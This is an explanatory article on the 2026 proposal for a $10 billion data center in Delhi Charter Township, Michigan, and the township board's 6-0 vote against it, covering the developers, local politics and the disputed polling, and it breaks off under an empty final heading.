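# Delhi Township, Michigan, and the $10 billion data center it rejected in 2026

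## What happened in Delhi Township, and who took part?

Delhi Charter Township is a suburb of about 28,000 people south of Lansing, the capital of Michigan. On 30 October 2026, its elected board voted 6-0 to oppose a $10 billion data center, a campus full of computers that store data and run software, including AI models. Residents had first heard of the plan three days earlier, when the regional economic development group Lansing Economic Area Partnership (LEAP) and the Colorado company Lighthouse Sustainability announced that they were considering a 423-acre site in the township. Lighthouse withdrew on 9 November.

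The proposal lasted thirteen days. *Amid furor over data center secrecy, Michigan developers try a new approach* (House, 2026), an article on the nonprofit news site Bridge Michigan, reported on the day of the announcement that the backers had not started filing land use papers or found a company to occupy the finished buildings. The board therefore stated its opposition well before anyone could have brought it a plan to approve.

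The main dates are these:

- April 2026: The township adopts a one-year moratorium (a temporary halt) on data center development, to run until April 2027.
- Tuesday 27 October: LEAP and Lighthouse announce that they are considering the site, and hold out an online meeting for the same evening.
- Wednesday 28 October: The township announces that it has left LEAP. Officials call a special board meeting for Friday.
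- Friday 30 October: The board votes 6-0 for a resolution against the data center.
- Saturday 31 October: Gary Dorris, the chief executive of Lighthouse, says the company has not decided what to do next.
- Monday 9 November: Lighthouse informs LEAP that it is withdrawing.

A national election fell on 3 November, between the vote and the withdrawal. Republicans and Democrats were trying to outdo each other in opposing data centers, according to *Data center plans unclear after Delhi Township meeting goes against proposal* (Ellis, 2026), a report in the newspaper Lansing City Pulse.

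The public broadcaster WKAR covered the proposal on the first day in *Data center development proposed for Delhi Charter Township* (Witke, 2026), whose summary gives the price as $10 million. This is almost certainly a mistake. WKAR's later report, *Delhi Township no longer being eyed for data center project* (Roth, 2026), and the City Pulse reports give the price as $10 billion.

### Data centers and the demand for large ones

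The law firm Perkins Coie (2025) describes data centers as facilities that store and manage large amounts of information. They contain racks of computers and the equipment that powers them, cools them and connects them to networks. Most people use data centers every day without noticing, whenever they open an email or stream a film.

AI has led companies to want larger data centers. Training a large AI model takes many thousands of specialized chips working on one calculation, often for weeks. The chips constantly exchange results, which is one reason to keep them close together. Once the model is trained, it needs more chips to answer users at all hours. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, so they also need a lot of cooling. A company planning an AI data center therefore tends to look for a large piece of land with a very large power supply. Perkins Coie links the rapid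 advance of AI to rising demand for suitable land, and lists location as the first thing a buyer should consider, especially whether the land is near a major, reliable source of power.

The industry measures data centers by the power they draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW). A hyperscale data center is a very large one that serves a big cloud or AI company and often draws hundreds of megawatts. The Delhi proposal was well within that class. City Pulse reported 700 MW in its account of the announcement, and Bridge Michigan reported up to 1 GW in its account of the vote.

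Other places in Michigan had faced the question of whether to accept data centers before Delhi did. WKAR groups its reporting on the subject under the title "Michigan's Data Center Divide". In February 2026, local officials could already consult the University of Michigan's *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026), which covers the basics as well as energy and water consumption and wastewater.

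### The township and its powers

Delhi Township covers about 29 square miles of Ingham County. The 2020 census counted 27,710 residents, up from 25,877 in 2010. More than nine in ten live in Holt, which is why many reports refer to a "Holt data center". But Holt is unincorporated, so it has no city government, and the township makes decisions about its land.

A charter township is a Michigan local government with somewhat wider powers than an ordinary township. Delhi's board has seven members: a supervisor, a clerk, a treasurer and four trustees. A total of six votes therefore means that one member did not vote. The board adopts ordinances (local laws), approves the budget and contracts, and directs the township manager, according to Delhi Township's *Board of Trustees* page.

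The supervisor is Eddie Montemayor, who succeeded John Hayhoe in 2024, according to *Elected Officials*, a list on a Holt local history site. The supervisor has one vote on the board, but also runs its meetings, may call special ones, appoints members of the township's commissions and helps set the board's agenda, as Delhi Township's *Supervisor* page explains. Voters elect the supervisor every four years, at the presidential election, so Montemayor was not due to face them in 2026, but at least one trustee was. The board had appointed Wendi King after a newly elected trustee failed to file the required paperwork or take the oath, and FOX 47 News reported that King would have to run in November 2026 to serve out the term. That election came four days after the data center vote.

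Tracy Miller, the township manager, is appointed and has no vote on the board. She works with the board and the township's departments and handles daily administration. The division of labor between manager and board came into dispute at the end, when Dorris blamed Miller for the outcome and said that the board largely followed her lead (Ellis, 2026, *Delhi Township data center deal appears to be withdrawn*). Formally, the board directs the manager. Dorris could still be right, since a manager can have plenty of influence without a vote, but the decision was formally the board's, and no board member voted against it.

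Three kinds of official act matter in what follows, and they differ a good deal in legal force.

Zoning divides a township into districts and sets what owners may build in each, and rezoning changes what is allowed on a piece of land. Klemm (2026), in *Delhi Township terminates partnership with LEAP day after data center announcement*, reported for City Pulse that the Delhi site did not have industrial zoning. The township would have had to rezone it before anyone could build a data center there, even if the developers bought the land.

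A moratorium is a temporary halt on considering or approving a kind of development, usually to give a local government time to write rules. Delhi's had about six months left when LEAP and Lighthouse made their announcement, and they said they would use those months to consult residents and shape the project.

On 30 October the board voted for a resolution, which is a formal statement of its position and does not by itself change the law. The vote did not change the site's zoning or the moratorium's end date. It was legally the weakest of the three, but it showed the developers what response to expect if they requested rezoning, and they had already promised to back off if the community said no. If Lighthouse had pressed on, the township would have needed a stronger legal basis than a resolution.

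### LEAP

LEAP is a nonprofit that tries to bring employers and investment to three counties around Lansing: Ingham, Eaton and Clinton. It is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce, and has an attached charitable foundation. Companies and local governments pay yearly dues as members. The board has 91 members, 57 of them private-sector executives, according to *Growing the Next Generation of Opportunity* (2026), LEAP's presentation for prospective members. LEAP (2026) named Mark McDaniel, the head of the investment firm Cinnaire, as board chair for the year.

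LEAP charges municipalities with more than 10,000 people $15,000 a year and smaller ones $3,000, while its main company tiers run from $10,000 to $50,000. Delhi's population put it in the $15,000 band. LEAP tells prospective members that each dollar of dues has corresponded to $442.40 of private investment in the region. That figure is an average across the membership, so it doesn't show what Delhi got for its dues or gave up by leaving.

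Losing one township's dues would not have hurt LEAP much either. The presentation says that the group exists only because of its members' investment, which is a little misleading about where its money comes from. Cause IQ, a website that compiles figures on nonprofits, puts LEAP's 2023 revenue at about $46.2 million, with 19 employees. Even 91 members all paying the top rate would bring in less than $4.6 million. LEAP says that each dollar of membership is matched by $12.44 in grants, contracts and other funding. *Bob Trezise*, a profile by the Michigan Economic Development Corporation, mentions contracts to manage economic development for the City of Lansing and Ingham County. Because LEAP works so closely with public authorities, a member's public departure is probably a bigger problem for it than the missing dues.

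Bob Trezise has been LEAP's president and chief executive since November 2011, and was the public face of the data center announcement. LEAP's biography of him, *Bob Trezise*, credits the group's projects in that time with helping to create over 10,000 direct jobs, and puts their total value at $7.2 billion. The Delhi data center, at $10 billion, would have been worth more than all of them together, which may partly explain why LEAP was willing to take up such an unpopular kind of project. However, a data center's price is largely the price of the machines in it, so it is a poor guide to how many people will work there.

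Delhi Township, which would have had to rezone the land, and a company linked to the land's owner both belonged to LEAP, a development group. LEAP's June 2026 membership list includes 17 local governments, with Montemayor listed for Delhi Township. It also includes DTN Management, a property management company. House reported that a holding company associated with DTN owned the proposed site. The list does not establish that DTN had any role in the plan.

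Membership in LEAP did not give the township advance notice, either. Officials said they had known nothing of the plan, according to CBS News' *Delhi Township officials say they knew nothing about Holt-area data center plan*, and Schwartz (2026), in *Delhi Township trustees to vote on opposing new data center*, also described them as caught off guard. LEAP deliberately went to residents before the board, which is usually approached first, in response to complaints about secret data center deals elsewhere. The township responded a day later by leaving LEAP. Ellis and Klemm (2026), in *Delhi Township considering data center resolution days after proposal made public*, noted that the proposal had few details at that point beyond its price and acreage.

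### Lighthouse Sustainability

Much less is on record about the company, Lighthouse Sustainability of Colorado. Two of its leaders, Gary Dorris and Paul Saferstein, sat beside Trezise at the press conference on 27 October. The company describes its focus as "environmental stewardship, energy affordability and community benefit", a phrase Klemm quoted. No earlier data center project by Lighthouse has been found, so people in Delhi could not easily check that description against a finished site. It is a different company from LightHouse Data Centers of New York, which had no part in these events.

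Ellis calls Lighthouse a "pre-development group". Such a group secures the land, arranges for power, seeks permits and tries to win local consent, then looks for an end user, the company that will occupy and run the data center. Trezise said that companies were interested in Delhi but named none.

This arrangement is common in the industry. In *Can a developer turn data centers' reputation around?*, an episode of the energy podcast Volts, Roberts (2026) writes that people who argue about data centers tend to picture Amazon or Meta, but a developer they have never heard of often buys the land, lines up power and deals with county officials. Roberts asks who can then deliver on promises of sustainability, and who can be held to them. Delhi faced this question from the first day, because LEAP and Lighthouse were offering at least $20 million for a community fund, along with other benefits, as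 part of a plan for a data center that some other company would eventually have to pay for and run. Unless a contract or a permit bound that company, residents could rely only on promises from LEAP and Lighthouse.

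## What did LEAP and Lighthouse propose?

LEAP and Lighthouse had a site in mind, a rough size and price, and a plan for consulting residents, but no design, application or end user.

### The site

The site lies off College Road and covers 423 acres, a little over 2% of the township. Klemm calls it the Holt Economic Opportunity Park, but the land did not have industrial zoning.

Klemm describes housing complexes around the site as well as factories, including those of the steel processor RSDC of Michigan and the aircraft engine maker Pratt & Whitney. A highway also borders the site, according to House. The factories made industrial use easier to imagine there than in open countryside, but the housing meant that many people would have lived next to the data center.

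It is unclear whether Lighthouse had already agreed on terms for buying the land from its owner, the holding company associated with DTN Management.

### Size and price

City Pulse put the project at 700 MW, while *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin* (House, 2026) put it at "up to" 1 GW. Both could be right, since 1 GW is a maximum and 700 MW may have been the expected load or a first stage. The project had no design, so both figures could only be rough estimates.

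Either figure would have been ordinary for the industry. Bridge Michigan (2025) equated 5 GW of demand with four to six average hyperscale data centers, or roughly 0.8 to 1.25 GW each. Google's planned campus in Van Buren Township, near Detroit, is much larger, at 2.7 GW, yet it would occupy only 130 acres of a 282-acre site, according to CommercialSearch's *Google to Build 2.7 GW Campus in Michigan*. The Delhi site therefore had enough land for 1 GW, with room for buffers or expansion. Electricity supply was more likely than land to limit the project's size.

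The $10 billion price works out to about $14 million per megawatt for a 700 MW data center, or $10 million per megawatt for a 1 GW one. American developers pay roughly that much for the buildings and their power and cooling equipment. AI chips usually cost much more than the buildings and equipment, so the $10 billion may not have included them. If so, the end user would have spent far more than the announced price.

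### The benefits on offer

Besides the community fund of at least $20 million, the backers said the project would bring in an estimated $50 million in added taxes. It is unclear how many years either figure covered, which makes the offer very hard to judge.

The $20 million fund comes to about $720 per township resident. The $50 million tax figure has no stated period. It would total $1 billion over 20 years if it is an annual amount, but would average $2.5 million a year if it is the total for those 20 years.

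A deal in Alabama gives some sense of scale. Everett (2026), in *Tuscaloosa County lands $3.2 billion data center*, reported community benefits of $270 million over 20 years, or about 8% of that project's price. If the Delhi figures were totals, they came to $70 million, or 0.7% of the price. If the $50 million was a yearly figure and continued for 20 years, the total was about 10%. So relative to its price, the Delhi project might have offered less than a tenth as much as the Alabama one, or somewhat more. (The two developers may also have counted different things as benefits.)

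Offers like this had become common by 2026. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026), an article on the news site NOTUS, covered developers who were "spending their way into communities", and its full title also lists a lazy river and cash as possible gifts. Ellis was not very impressed by the offer to Delhi, writing that the project "dangled millions and millions" in incentives and other benefits.

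### Predevelopment as a business

LEAP had done predevelopment for years with other kinds of business in mind. LEAP's *$240,000 initial state site readiness fund will help Lansing region* describes a state grant for preparing four sites around Lansing. Trezise argued in it that competition for businesses is fierce, and that companies know they will not have to wait for a "shovel-ready" site. When a site in Bingham Township won an award, LEAP explained that a related state program pays for infrastructure and for communities to hire engineers and consultants.

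In those cases the state pays, and hopes for jobs and tax revenue in return. A private developer needs a profit, and usually spends money for a long time before it earns any. It often begins by paying a landowner for an option, which is the right to buy the land later at an agreed price. An option costs much less than the land itself. The developer then pays engineers to study the site, asks the electric utility how much power it can deliver and when, and hires lawyers and planners to seek rezoning and permits. The end user, its landlord or their lenders typically pay for construction, which comes later and costs far more.

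The developer earns its money once a company wants the site. It may sell the land, with power arrangements and approvals in place, for much more than the bare land would sell for, or it may stay on as builder and landlord. Rowan, a data center developer, says in *What We Do* that it offers "powered shells", which are buildings with a power supply that the tenant fits out, and buildings designed for a particular tenant. It is unclear which of these Lighthouse intended, or how it and LEAP would have divided the early costs.

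The obvious risk is that no company will come. In 2012, the founder of a planned data center park near the Colorado–Wyoming border had worked out its infrastructure and was waiting for a wealthy company to build it, according to Clean Energy Authority's *Niobrara Data Center and Energy Park ready for development*. By the time of the Delhi announcement, demand was less of a worry. DelBianco, head of the tech industry group NetChoice, told Bridge Michigan that developers needed to build a new hyperscale data center every week to keep up with it.

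Local opposition had become a bigger worry. Bridge Michigan reported in late 2025 that for nearly every new proposal in the state, opponents seemed to have gotten another one canceled or postponed. A local refusal did not always stop a project. The board of Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, voted 4-1 in September 2025 against rezoning about 575 acres of farmland. The developer, Related Digital, sued, and the settlement let construction go ahead with a noise limit and a promise not to expand, as Busse and Dhandapani (2025) reported for the broadcaster Michigan Public. But a lawsuit costs money and may fail, so a company choosing between sites would presumably prefer one without local opposition.

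This gives a developer a financial reason to ask residents early. To use invented numbers, suppose preparing a site costs $4 million, a prepared site sells for $40 million more than the land cost, and one community in five consents. The developer then makes an average of $4 million per attempt: a fifth of $40 million, minus the $4 million for preparation. Now suppose it can learn for $500,000 whether a community will refuse, and gives up on those that will. It then spends $4 million on one site in five and $500,000 on each of the other four, and its average profit rises to $6.8 million per attempt.

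The calculation assumes that asking residents early does not make them more likely to refuse, which is doubtful. Residents who hear of a data center before it has been designed cannot learn how loud it will be, how much water it will use or who will run it, and they may reasonably assume the worst. A developer that waits can answer more of their questions, but by then residents may suspect that officials have already made up their minds.

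### Secrecy in earlier Michigan projects

Many people in Michigan already suspected this. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract to keep certain information secret. Companies looking for data center sites often ask local officials to sign one before discussing details, for ordinary business reasons. A landowner who learns that Google is the buyer will probably ask for more money, and competitors would like to know where Google is expanding. But the officials who sign may later have to vote on the rezoning, and they answer to residents who don't have the same information.

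State Representative Reggie Miller, a Democrat from Van Buren Township, said that officials usually sign NDAs and decide to support a project before the public hears of it, and that the developer then tries to get it approved quickly. Miller introduced a bill to bar public officials from signing NDAs about data centers, Planet Detroit reported.

In one example from Miller's own township, the developer Panattoni introduced a data center in 2024 under the name "Project Cannoli", according to Michigan Public's *What to know about a proposed data center in Wayne County* (2026). The company behind it was Google, but the township's planning commission had already voted for the preliminary site plan by the time CommercialSearch reported this.

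In Howell Township, northwest of Ann Arbor, leaked documents first revealed the developers' names, and the involvement of Meta, Facebook's owner, became public only later. Barn Raiser's *Data centers are reshaping local politics in the Great Lakes* adds that the landowner at first would not tell a local critic much about the company.

Officials in Howell and Van Buren townships replied that the agreements had kept little or no information about the data centers from the public. They may be right, but residents could not easily check. Jeff Milling, the supervisor of Dorr Township in West Michigan, signed an agreement and later said "I'll never sign one again", according to Hoodline's *Microsoft gag order shredded as West Michigan towns finally talk* (2026), which took the remark from another news site.

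Complaints about secrecy went beyond townships. In December 2025, protesters at the state Capitol demanded an end to officials' NDAs and to what they called "secret deals" between utilities and data center developers. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, held up a sign showing pages of redacted information. Residents also raised NDAs at a crowded legislative hearing, by which time developers had floated proposals in more than 15 Michigan communities, according to Bridge Michigan's *Overflow crowd tells Lansing lawmakers stop secrecy around data centers*. Secrecy was also a concern outside Michigan. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) begins with a Louisiana beekeeper who wanted to know why there was so little information about a 300-acre site near his hives.

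Some people had already asked for roughly what LEAP tried. Exactly a year before the Delhi vote, House and Gardner (2025) quoted a man who wanted economic development officials to get more buy-in upfront for projects that could reshape a community. He compared data centers with battery plants, which had also come to Michigan towns that did not want them.

### "A process today, not a project"

LEAP reversed the usual order by "announcing a process today, not a project", as Trezise told reporters on 27 October. He said people had called for the public "to know everything and to know everything first". The backers said they had not signed any NDAs, and CBS News quoted the township manager as saying that officials "have not, and will not" sign one.

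LEAP may have drawn too broad a lesson from the earlier disputes. People had objected to officials keeping secrets from them, but that didn't mean they wanted their elected board left out of the first conversation. The board did not want to be left out either. LEAP could have briefed the board in public, or told officials and residents on the same morning, without anyone signing anything.

The absence of NDAs was also a smaller concession than it sounds, because LEAP and Lighthouse had not chosen a company to use the data center, and that company often has the most to keep secret. Avoiding NDAs would have been harder once a large tech company made confidentiality a condition of negotiating.

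House's article gives two different schedules for the consultation after the first evening's online meeting. Its summary lists monthly community meetings, while the main text describes weekly public meetings and gatherings of a residents' advisory committee over the following months. LEAP may have planned some events weekly and others monthly, or one of the schedules may be a mistake. Weekly meetings seem slightly more likely because the main text is more detailed. That would have meant about 25 meetings instead of six over the six months left in the township's moratorium. It is also unclear who would have chosen the committee's members, or whether the committee could have done more than advise.

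The most important part of the offer was the promise to leave if the community said no. It could have given residents more power than they usually have, because a developer can sue when its rezoning request is rejected, as Related Digital did in Saline. But LEAP and Lighthouse do not seem to have decided what would count as a no, such as a township board vote, a referendum or an independent poll. Without an agreed test, they would have had to judge for themselves whether the community had refused, and Lighthouse had a financial interest in the answer.

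## How did the township respond, and how did the proposal end?

The township first responded on 27 October, when officials said they had known nothing about the plan and the manager, Tracy Miller, ruled out signing any non-disclosure agreement, CBS News reported. This was firmer than the stance of York Township, south of Ann Arbor, whose clerk said only that the board would not enter into an agreement without a public vote, according to Planet Detroit.

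Delhi's officials had good reason to say this quickly. Some residents of Howell Township had complained that officials withheld information for months before developers tried to rush a project through. Delhi belonged to the group promoting the data center, so its residents could easily have suspected something similar.

Neither side was defending NDAs. The quarrel was over LEAP's decision to announce the plan without telling the board.

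### Leaving LEAP

The township announced on Wednesday 28 October that it had withdrawn from LEAP, less than 24 hours after the proposal became public, according to Ellis. Officials also called the special board meeting that day.

It is unclear who decided to leave. The special meeting was still two days away, and Michigan's Open Meetings Act requires at least 18 hours' public notice for one, so the supervisor or the manager probably acted without a formal board vote. If the manager decided, that would lend some support to Dorris's later complaint about Miller's influence, although the board showed no sign of disagreeing.

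Leaving LEAP was a step the township could take at once, and it made clear to residents that their officials were not partners in the plan. It did little to stop the data center, because LEAP and Lighthouse needed the township to rezone the land whether or not it was a LEAP member. It also did not end LEAP's role in the area, since LEAP has had contracts to manage economic development for Ingham County, which includes Delhi.

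On Thursday, Governor Gretchen Whitmer was also asked for her position. She said the project would have to win over residents, Roth (2026) reported in *Whitmer says Delhi Township data center project will have to win local support*. This was close to what LEAP had promised, and it also left unclear how anyone would measure that support.

### The meeting on 30 October

People near Delhi were already arguing about data centers. A photograph with Schwartz's report shows protesters outside a town hall meeting on 14 September in Mason, a small city a few miles south. Delhi's special meeting, on a Friday evening, drew far more people than the room could hold.

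The township had not arranged any overflow space. People who could not get in waited in a vestibule in the building, and at one point they outnumbered those in the room, according to Ellis. The Open Meetings Act gives the public the right to attend a board's meetings and to speak at them under rules the board sets. A bigger room probably would not have changed the result, though. House, who was there for Bridge Michigan, described a packed crowd that was mostly opposed, and Ellis called the meeting "a blistering night of criticism".

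Before the vote, township supervisor Eddie Montemayor gave two reasons for opposing the project. The first was Lighthouse's conduct, particularly its phone calls and mailers. Montemayor also objected more broadly, saying that the board would not stand for "data centers in Delhi Township". A better design would not have addressed either objection.

The board had voted by about ten past eight, when Bridge Michigan published House's report of the result.

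### The resolution

According to House, the board used the resolution to formally object to the data center, cite "overwhelming" opposition, and ask the developers to "cease all efforts".

After three days, the board used the word "overwhelming" to describe public opinion. It had reasonable grounds, since both the crowd and the comments the township had received were heavily against the project. But people who are angry about a proposal are more likely to write in or turn up than people who don't mind it. LEAP and Lighthouse had wanted about six months to find out what residents thought, but the board evidently saw no need to wait.

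The request to "cease all efforts" was broader than a refusal to rezone. Read literally, it also covered the public meetings, the residents' advisory committee, any further calls or mailers, and the search for a company to use the site. The board presumably made it a request because the township could not force a private company to stop talking to residents or potential customers. House describes the request as addressed to the developers in general, so it seems to have been meant for LEAP as well as Lighthouse. The township had left LEAP two days earlier, so it could no longer use its membership to press LEAP to comply.

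It is less clear whether the board opposed this data center or all data centers. WKAR's *Delhi Township Board to consider opposing data centers tonight* (2026) used the plural on the morning of the meeting, and so did Montemayor in the remarks before the vote. But Schwartz's headline two days earlier referred to a vote on a "new data center", and after the meeting both House and Ellis described the resolution as opposing the project that LEAP and Lighthouse had pitched. The narrower reading is more likely, because a request to stop work only makes sense if it is addressed to a company that has started work, as Lighthouse had.

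The difference could matter if another developer approaches the township. If the resolution covered only this project, a new proposal would not contradict anything the board had adopted, though Montemayor's remarks suggest it would be unwelcome.

The seven-member board voted 6-0. Most likely one member was absent, since officials had called the meeting only two days ahead, for the evening before Halloween. An abstention is possible, but reporters usually mention those, and Ellis called the vote unanimous. A seat may also have been vacant, though not the one the board had earlier filled by appointing Wendi King. The seventh member could not have changed the outcome, because four votes are a majority of the full board.

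### Who should have heard first?

WKAR described tensions between township officials and regional development leaders. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether LEAP should have gone to the township board before it went to residents, and both said they were defending the public's right to be heard.

Klemm notes that going to the board is "the typical first step", but LEAP had vowed "radical transparency", in House's summary. There was a decent argument for telling residents first, because in the cases that had angered people, officials knew about a data center long before residents did. If LEAP had quietly told Montemayor and Miller a month ahead, residents could have made the same complaint in Delhi.

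Under LEAP's plan, the board kept its power to decide. If residents had wanted to go ahead, someone would still have had to apply for rezoning, and the board could have refused. LEAP's view was that the board did not yet have a project to consider.

The officials' case rests on the powers of an elected board, which can hire engineers and lawyers, question a developer in public and insist on written answers. Residents at an online meeting have much less power to get answers, and most have no time to study electricity contracts. The board had also adopted the moratorium itself, but LEAP and Lighthouse had not asked the board before proposing to use the remaining time to win residents over. The township was a member of LEAP, so it had some reason to expect LEAP to contact it.

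LEAP was right that private briefings had damaged trust elsewhere, but the officials have the stronger argument about what to do instead. Bypassing the board also seems to have been a tactical mistake. Officials who have discussed a plan for weeks may want to negotiate conditions, or at least have some reason to hear the developer out. Delhi's officials had no such stake in the plan because they learned of it when everyone else did. They had no answers to give and could oppose it immediately without having to explain earlier dealings.

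Still, an earlier conversation probably would not have saved the project. The board had halted data center development in April, well before any quarrel with LEAP, and most residents who spoke up also opposed the plan. The order of the announcements likely affected the speed and tone of the refusal more than the decision itself.

### The withdrawal

LEAP and Lighthouse had said they would back off if the community said no, but they did not on the night of the vote. The next day Dorris told Ellis that there were "multiple courses of action" and questioned whether the outcry reflected what the community really thought. The original promise was weak because the company could still doubt that the community had said no, even though the board believed it had.

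Lighthouse told LEAP on Monday 9 November, ten days after the vote, that it was withdrawing, and LEAP posted the news on its website. City Pulse reported in a headline the next morning that the deal "appears to be withdrawn". Later that day, Roth reported for WKAR that the township was no longer under consideration and described an immediate backlash from residents and officials.

The developers kept their promise, though a little late. It is hard to know how much the promise influenced their decision to leave, because a developer that cared only about money might well have made the same choice. Lighthouse needed a rezoning from a board that had just voted 6-0 against the project, and it had not yet found a company to pay for the buildings. Leaving in November was also much cheaper than spending years on engineering studies, applications and perhaps a lawsuit.

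The Lighthouse withdrawal left the future of the land largely open. The site still lacks industrial zoning, but its owner can look for other uses or buyers. Dorris said after the vote that the site held "a tremendous opportunity" for "some form of development", and hoped to help bring it about. That development need not be a data center. Ellis describes the 423 acres as "including" the Holt Economic Opportunity Park, whereas Klemm had treated the two as the same, so the proposal may have included some neighboring land. If it did, a later project could be much smaller and still use the park.

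As of early December 2026, the township is not known to have rejoined LEAP or replaced its moratorium with permanent rules for data centers.

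## What is known about the calls and mailers, and what did residents think?

Just before the vote on 30 October, township supervisor Eddie Montemayor said Lighthouse was "harassing our citizens with phone calls and deceitful mailers" to try to bully them, House reported. The next day Gary Dorris, the head of Lighthouse, suggested that the outcry did not reflect residents' real views. There is little public evidence for either statement.

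### The accusation

It is hard to tell whether Montemayor's accusation was fair, because nobody appears to have published a mailer or a call script. It is also unclear who made the calls, what the callers asked, how many residents they reached, and which statements Montemayor considered deceitful. Lighthouse is not known to have responded.

"Harassing" was Montemayor's description, not a legal finding. Michigan's stalking law defines harassment as repeated or continuing unwanted contact that would distress a reasonable person and does distress the recipient. It excludes conduct with a legitimate purpose. A few calls about a proposed development would probably not qualify.

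"Deceitful" would be easier to check, because anyone with a copy of the mailer could compare it with the facts, though few were available because the project had no design yet. Montemayor's word was justified if the mailer made firm promises about noise or water use, but much too strong if it only listed the community fund and the dates of public meetings.

The timing suggests that someone prepared the mailers before the announcement. Montemayor was complaining about them only three days later, which leaves very little time to write, print and deliver a mailing. Most companies would prepare mailers before announcing a project, but doing so is slightly at odds with LEAP's claim that it was only announcing a process.

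### Surveys that persuade

The calls may have been invitations to meetings, sales pitches or surveys. LEAP had said that residents' reactions would decide whether the plan went ahead, so it and Lighthouse had an obvious reason to survey them by phone, though even a genuine survey can sound like a sales pitch.

This is especially true of message testing, in which a pollster asks whether people support something, reads them arguments, and then asks again to show the client which arguments work. The Rainey Center, a policy group, tested messages about data centers this way. In the strongest result from three rounds of polling, support minus opposition rose by 31 points after voters heard that modern data centers recycle their water and reuse it for up to a decade. That result is a poor guide to how people would vote after a long local argument, because the voters had just heard a favorable claim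 and no opponent had told them that not every data center works that way.

In a push poll, the caller pretends to conduct a survey in order to spread a message, and often nobody analyzes the answers. The person who picks up the phone can't easily tell a push poll from message testing, since in both, a stranger reads out one-sided claims. Montemayor's complaint could therefore have been about either, or about calls that were not surveys at all.

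Critics of data centers ask slanted questions too. Progress Michigan, an advocacy group, told poll respondents that people were trying to stop data centers because of the drain on water, likely increases in utility bills and a lack of long-term jobs. It also told them that Saline Township residents had blocked one, although a settlement let that project go ahead. It then found that 60% supported a local moratorium. Many of them might have supported one anyway, but the poll cannot show how many.

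### Campaigns elsewhere in Michigan

The better-documented campaigns in Michigan relied on meetings and favorable surveys rather than calls and mailers. In Lyon Township, northwest of Detroit, the backers of a data center called Project Flex held a two-hour presentation in a packed high school auditorium in January 2026. The presenters included the companies Verrus and Walbridge, the electric utility DTE and a regional development group. They answered submitted questions but did not hold an open public comment session, according to Mathews (2026), *Presentation On Lyon Township Data Center Held Thursday Night*.

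Microsoft met residents of Lowell Charter Township, in West Michigan, on 5 March while it considered buying land there. Its *Lowell Charter Township public meeting recap* begins with the point that readers use a data center whenever they open an app or play an online game with friends. This is true, but it gives people little reason to want a data center nearby, because apps work just as well when the data center is far away.

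A company can choose the speakers and the format at meetings like these, but residents know who is talking to them, can hear one another's questions and can decide not to come. An unexpected phone call gives them none of these advantages, which may be why the calls in Delhi caused such resentment.

Business groups have also used surveys to argue for data centers. The Lansing Regional Chamber of Commerce publicized one in which communities with data centers rated noise and light pollution at 2.0 out of 10, and rated the operators 8.0 out of 10 as corporate partners. The chamber's account cites local officials, who have relevant experience with a finished data center. But officials who approved one have a reason to speak well of it and may not live close enough to hear it, so their answers are weak evidence of what the neighbors think.

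Residents who opposed a data center in Augusta Township, southeast of Ann Arbor, said they had found anonymous handwritten notes in their mailboxes and took them as threats, according to Inside Climate News' *A Michigan Town Hopes to Stop a Data Center*. It is unclear who wrote the notes, so they are not evidence against the developer there.

### Dorris's account of the community

Dorris told Ellis on 31 October that his team was seeing more positive responses than negative ones, based on software that gauges sentiment on Facebook and had identified 30 supporters. Township officials, however, counted hundreds of negative comments and fewer than ten supportive ones.

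Thirty people are about 0.1% of the township's population. If Lighthouse found more supporters than critics, it found fewer than 30 critics, at a time when the township was hearing from hundreds. The software probably captured only a small part of the discussion. Such programs generally analyze posts they can access, and neighbors often argue in private groups. The programs can also mistake sarcasm for praise in a comment like "Great, just what we need next to the apartments." Supportive Facebook comments may come from people who don't live in Delhi.

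The township's count, like the crowd at the meeting, probably overstates the share of residents who were angry. One person may write several times. Supporters also had less reason to speak up once officials had called a vote on opposing the project, and anyone who defended it on Friday would have faced a hostile crowd.

The township's count is still the better evidence. Hundreds of objections within days show that many people were upset, though not what share of residents agreed with them. Lighthouse's 30 supporters show only that the project had some support.

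Dorris also told Ellis that the township manager, Tracy Miller, had "preordained" the outcome. He was right that the result was hardly in doubt by Friday, but that does not mean Miller decided it. Dorris also blamed knee-jerk reactions, which weakens his claim about Miller, since an elected board facing such a strong public reaction would not need its manager to tell it how to vote.

Dorris predicted that Delhi would regret its opposition. President Donald Trump had made a harsher prediction, that communities which reject data centers would "end up being backwards and poor" (Briscoe, 2026, *New poll reveals majority of Michiganders oppose Data Centers*). Dorris could be right even though he had a financial interest in the project. Whether Delhi regrets the decision will depend partly on what someone eventually builds on the site.

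### What a sound survey would have needed

LEAP and Lighthouse could have settled much of this argument with a proper survey. The essential step is to choose people at random from a list that covers nearly all adult residents, such as a list of addresses, rather than relying on volunteers. The pollster then contacts the chosen people repeatedly, because those who answer at once may differ from those who don't. If too few people from a group such as renters or young adults respond, the pollster gives more weight to the answers from that group.

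The sample also has to be large enough. For a question that splits people evenly, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of people who answer. That is 4 percentage points with 600 answers and about 5 with 400. The size of the population barely matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so a survey of Delhi would have needed almost as many people as a survey of Michigan for the same margin of error.

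If one person in 20 agreed to take part by phone, a pollster would have to try 8,000 people, more than a third of Delhi's adults, to get 400 answers. Even an honest survey could have annoyed a lot of residents. Invitations by mail would have been less intrusive but slower.

The questions should come before any arguments and describe the project neutrally, including its size, its location and what the developer did not yet know. Asking how far each person lives from the site would also help, because people half a mile away have more at stake than people across the township, and an average could hide a sharp difference between the two groups.

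Residents would need to know who paid for the survey and how the pollster carried it out. The Detroit Regional Chamber's *Michigan Voter Survey* (2026) is a good example of such disclosure, stating that the polling firm Glengariff Group used live callers to interview 600 likely voters from 28 April to 1 May, with a margin of error of 4 points and 87.3% of interviews on cell phones. These details are particularly useful because the chamber supports large data centers, and readers can judge the method without trusting the sponsor. In Delhi, LEAP and the township could have hired a pollster together and agreed on the questions beforehand.

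### What the polls found

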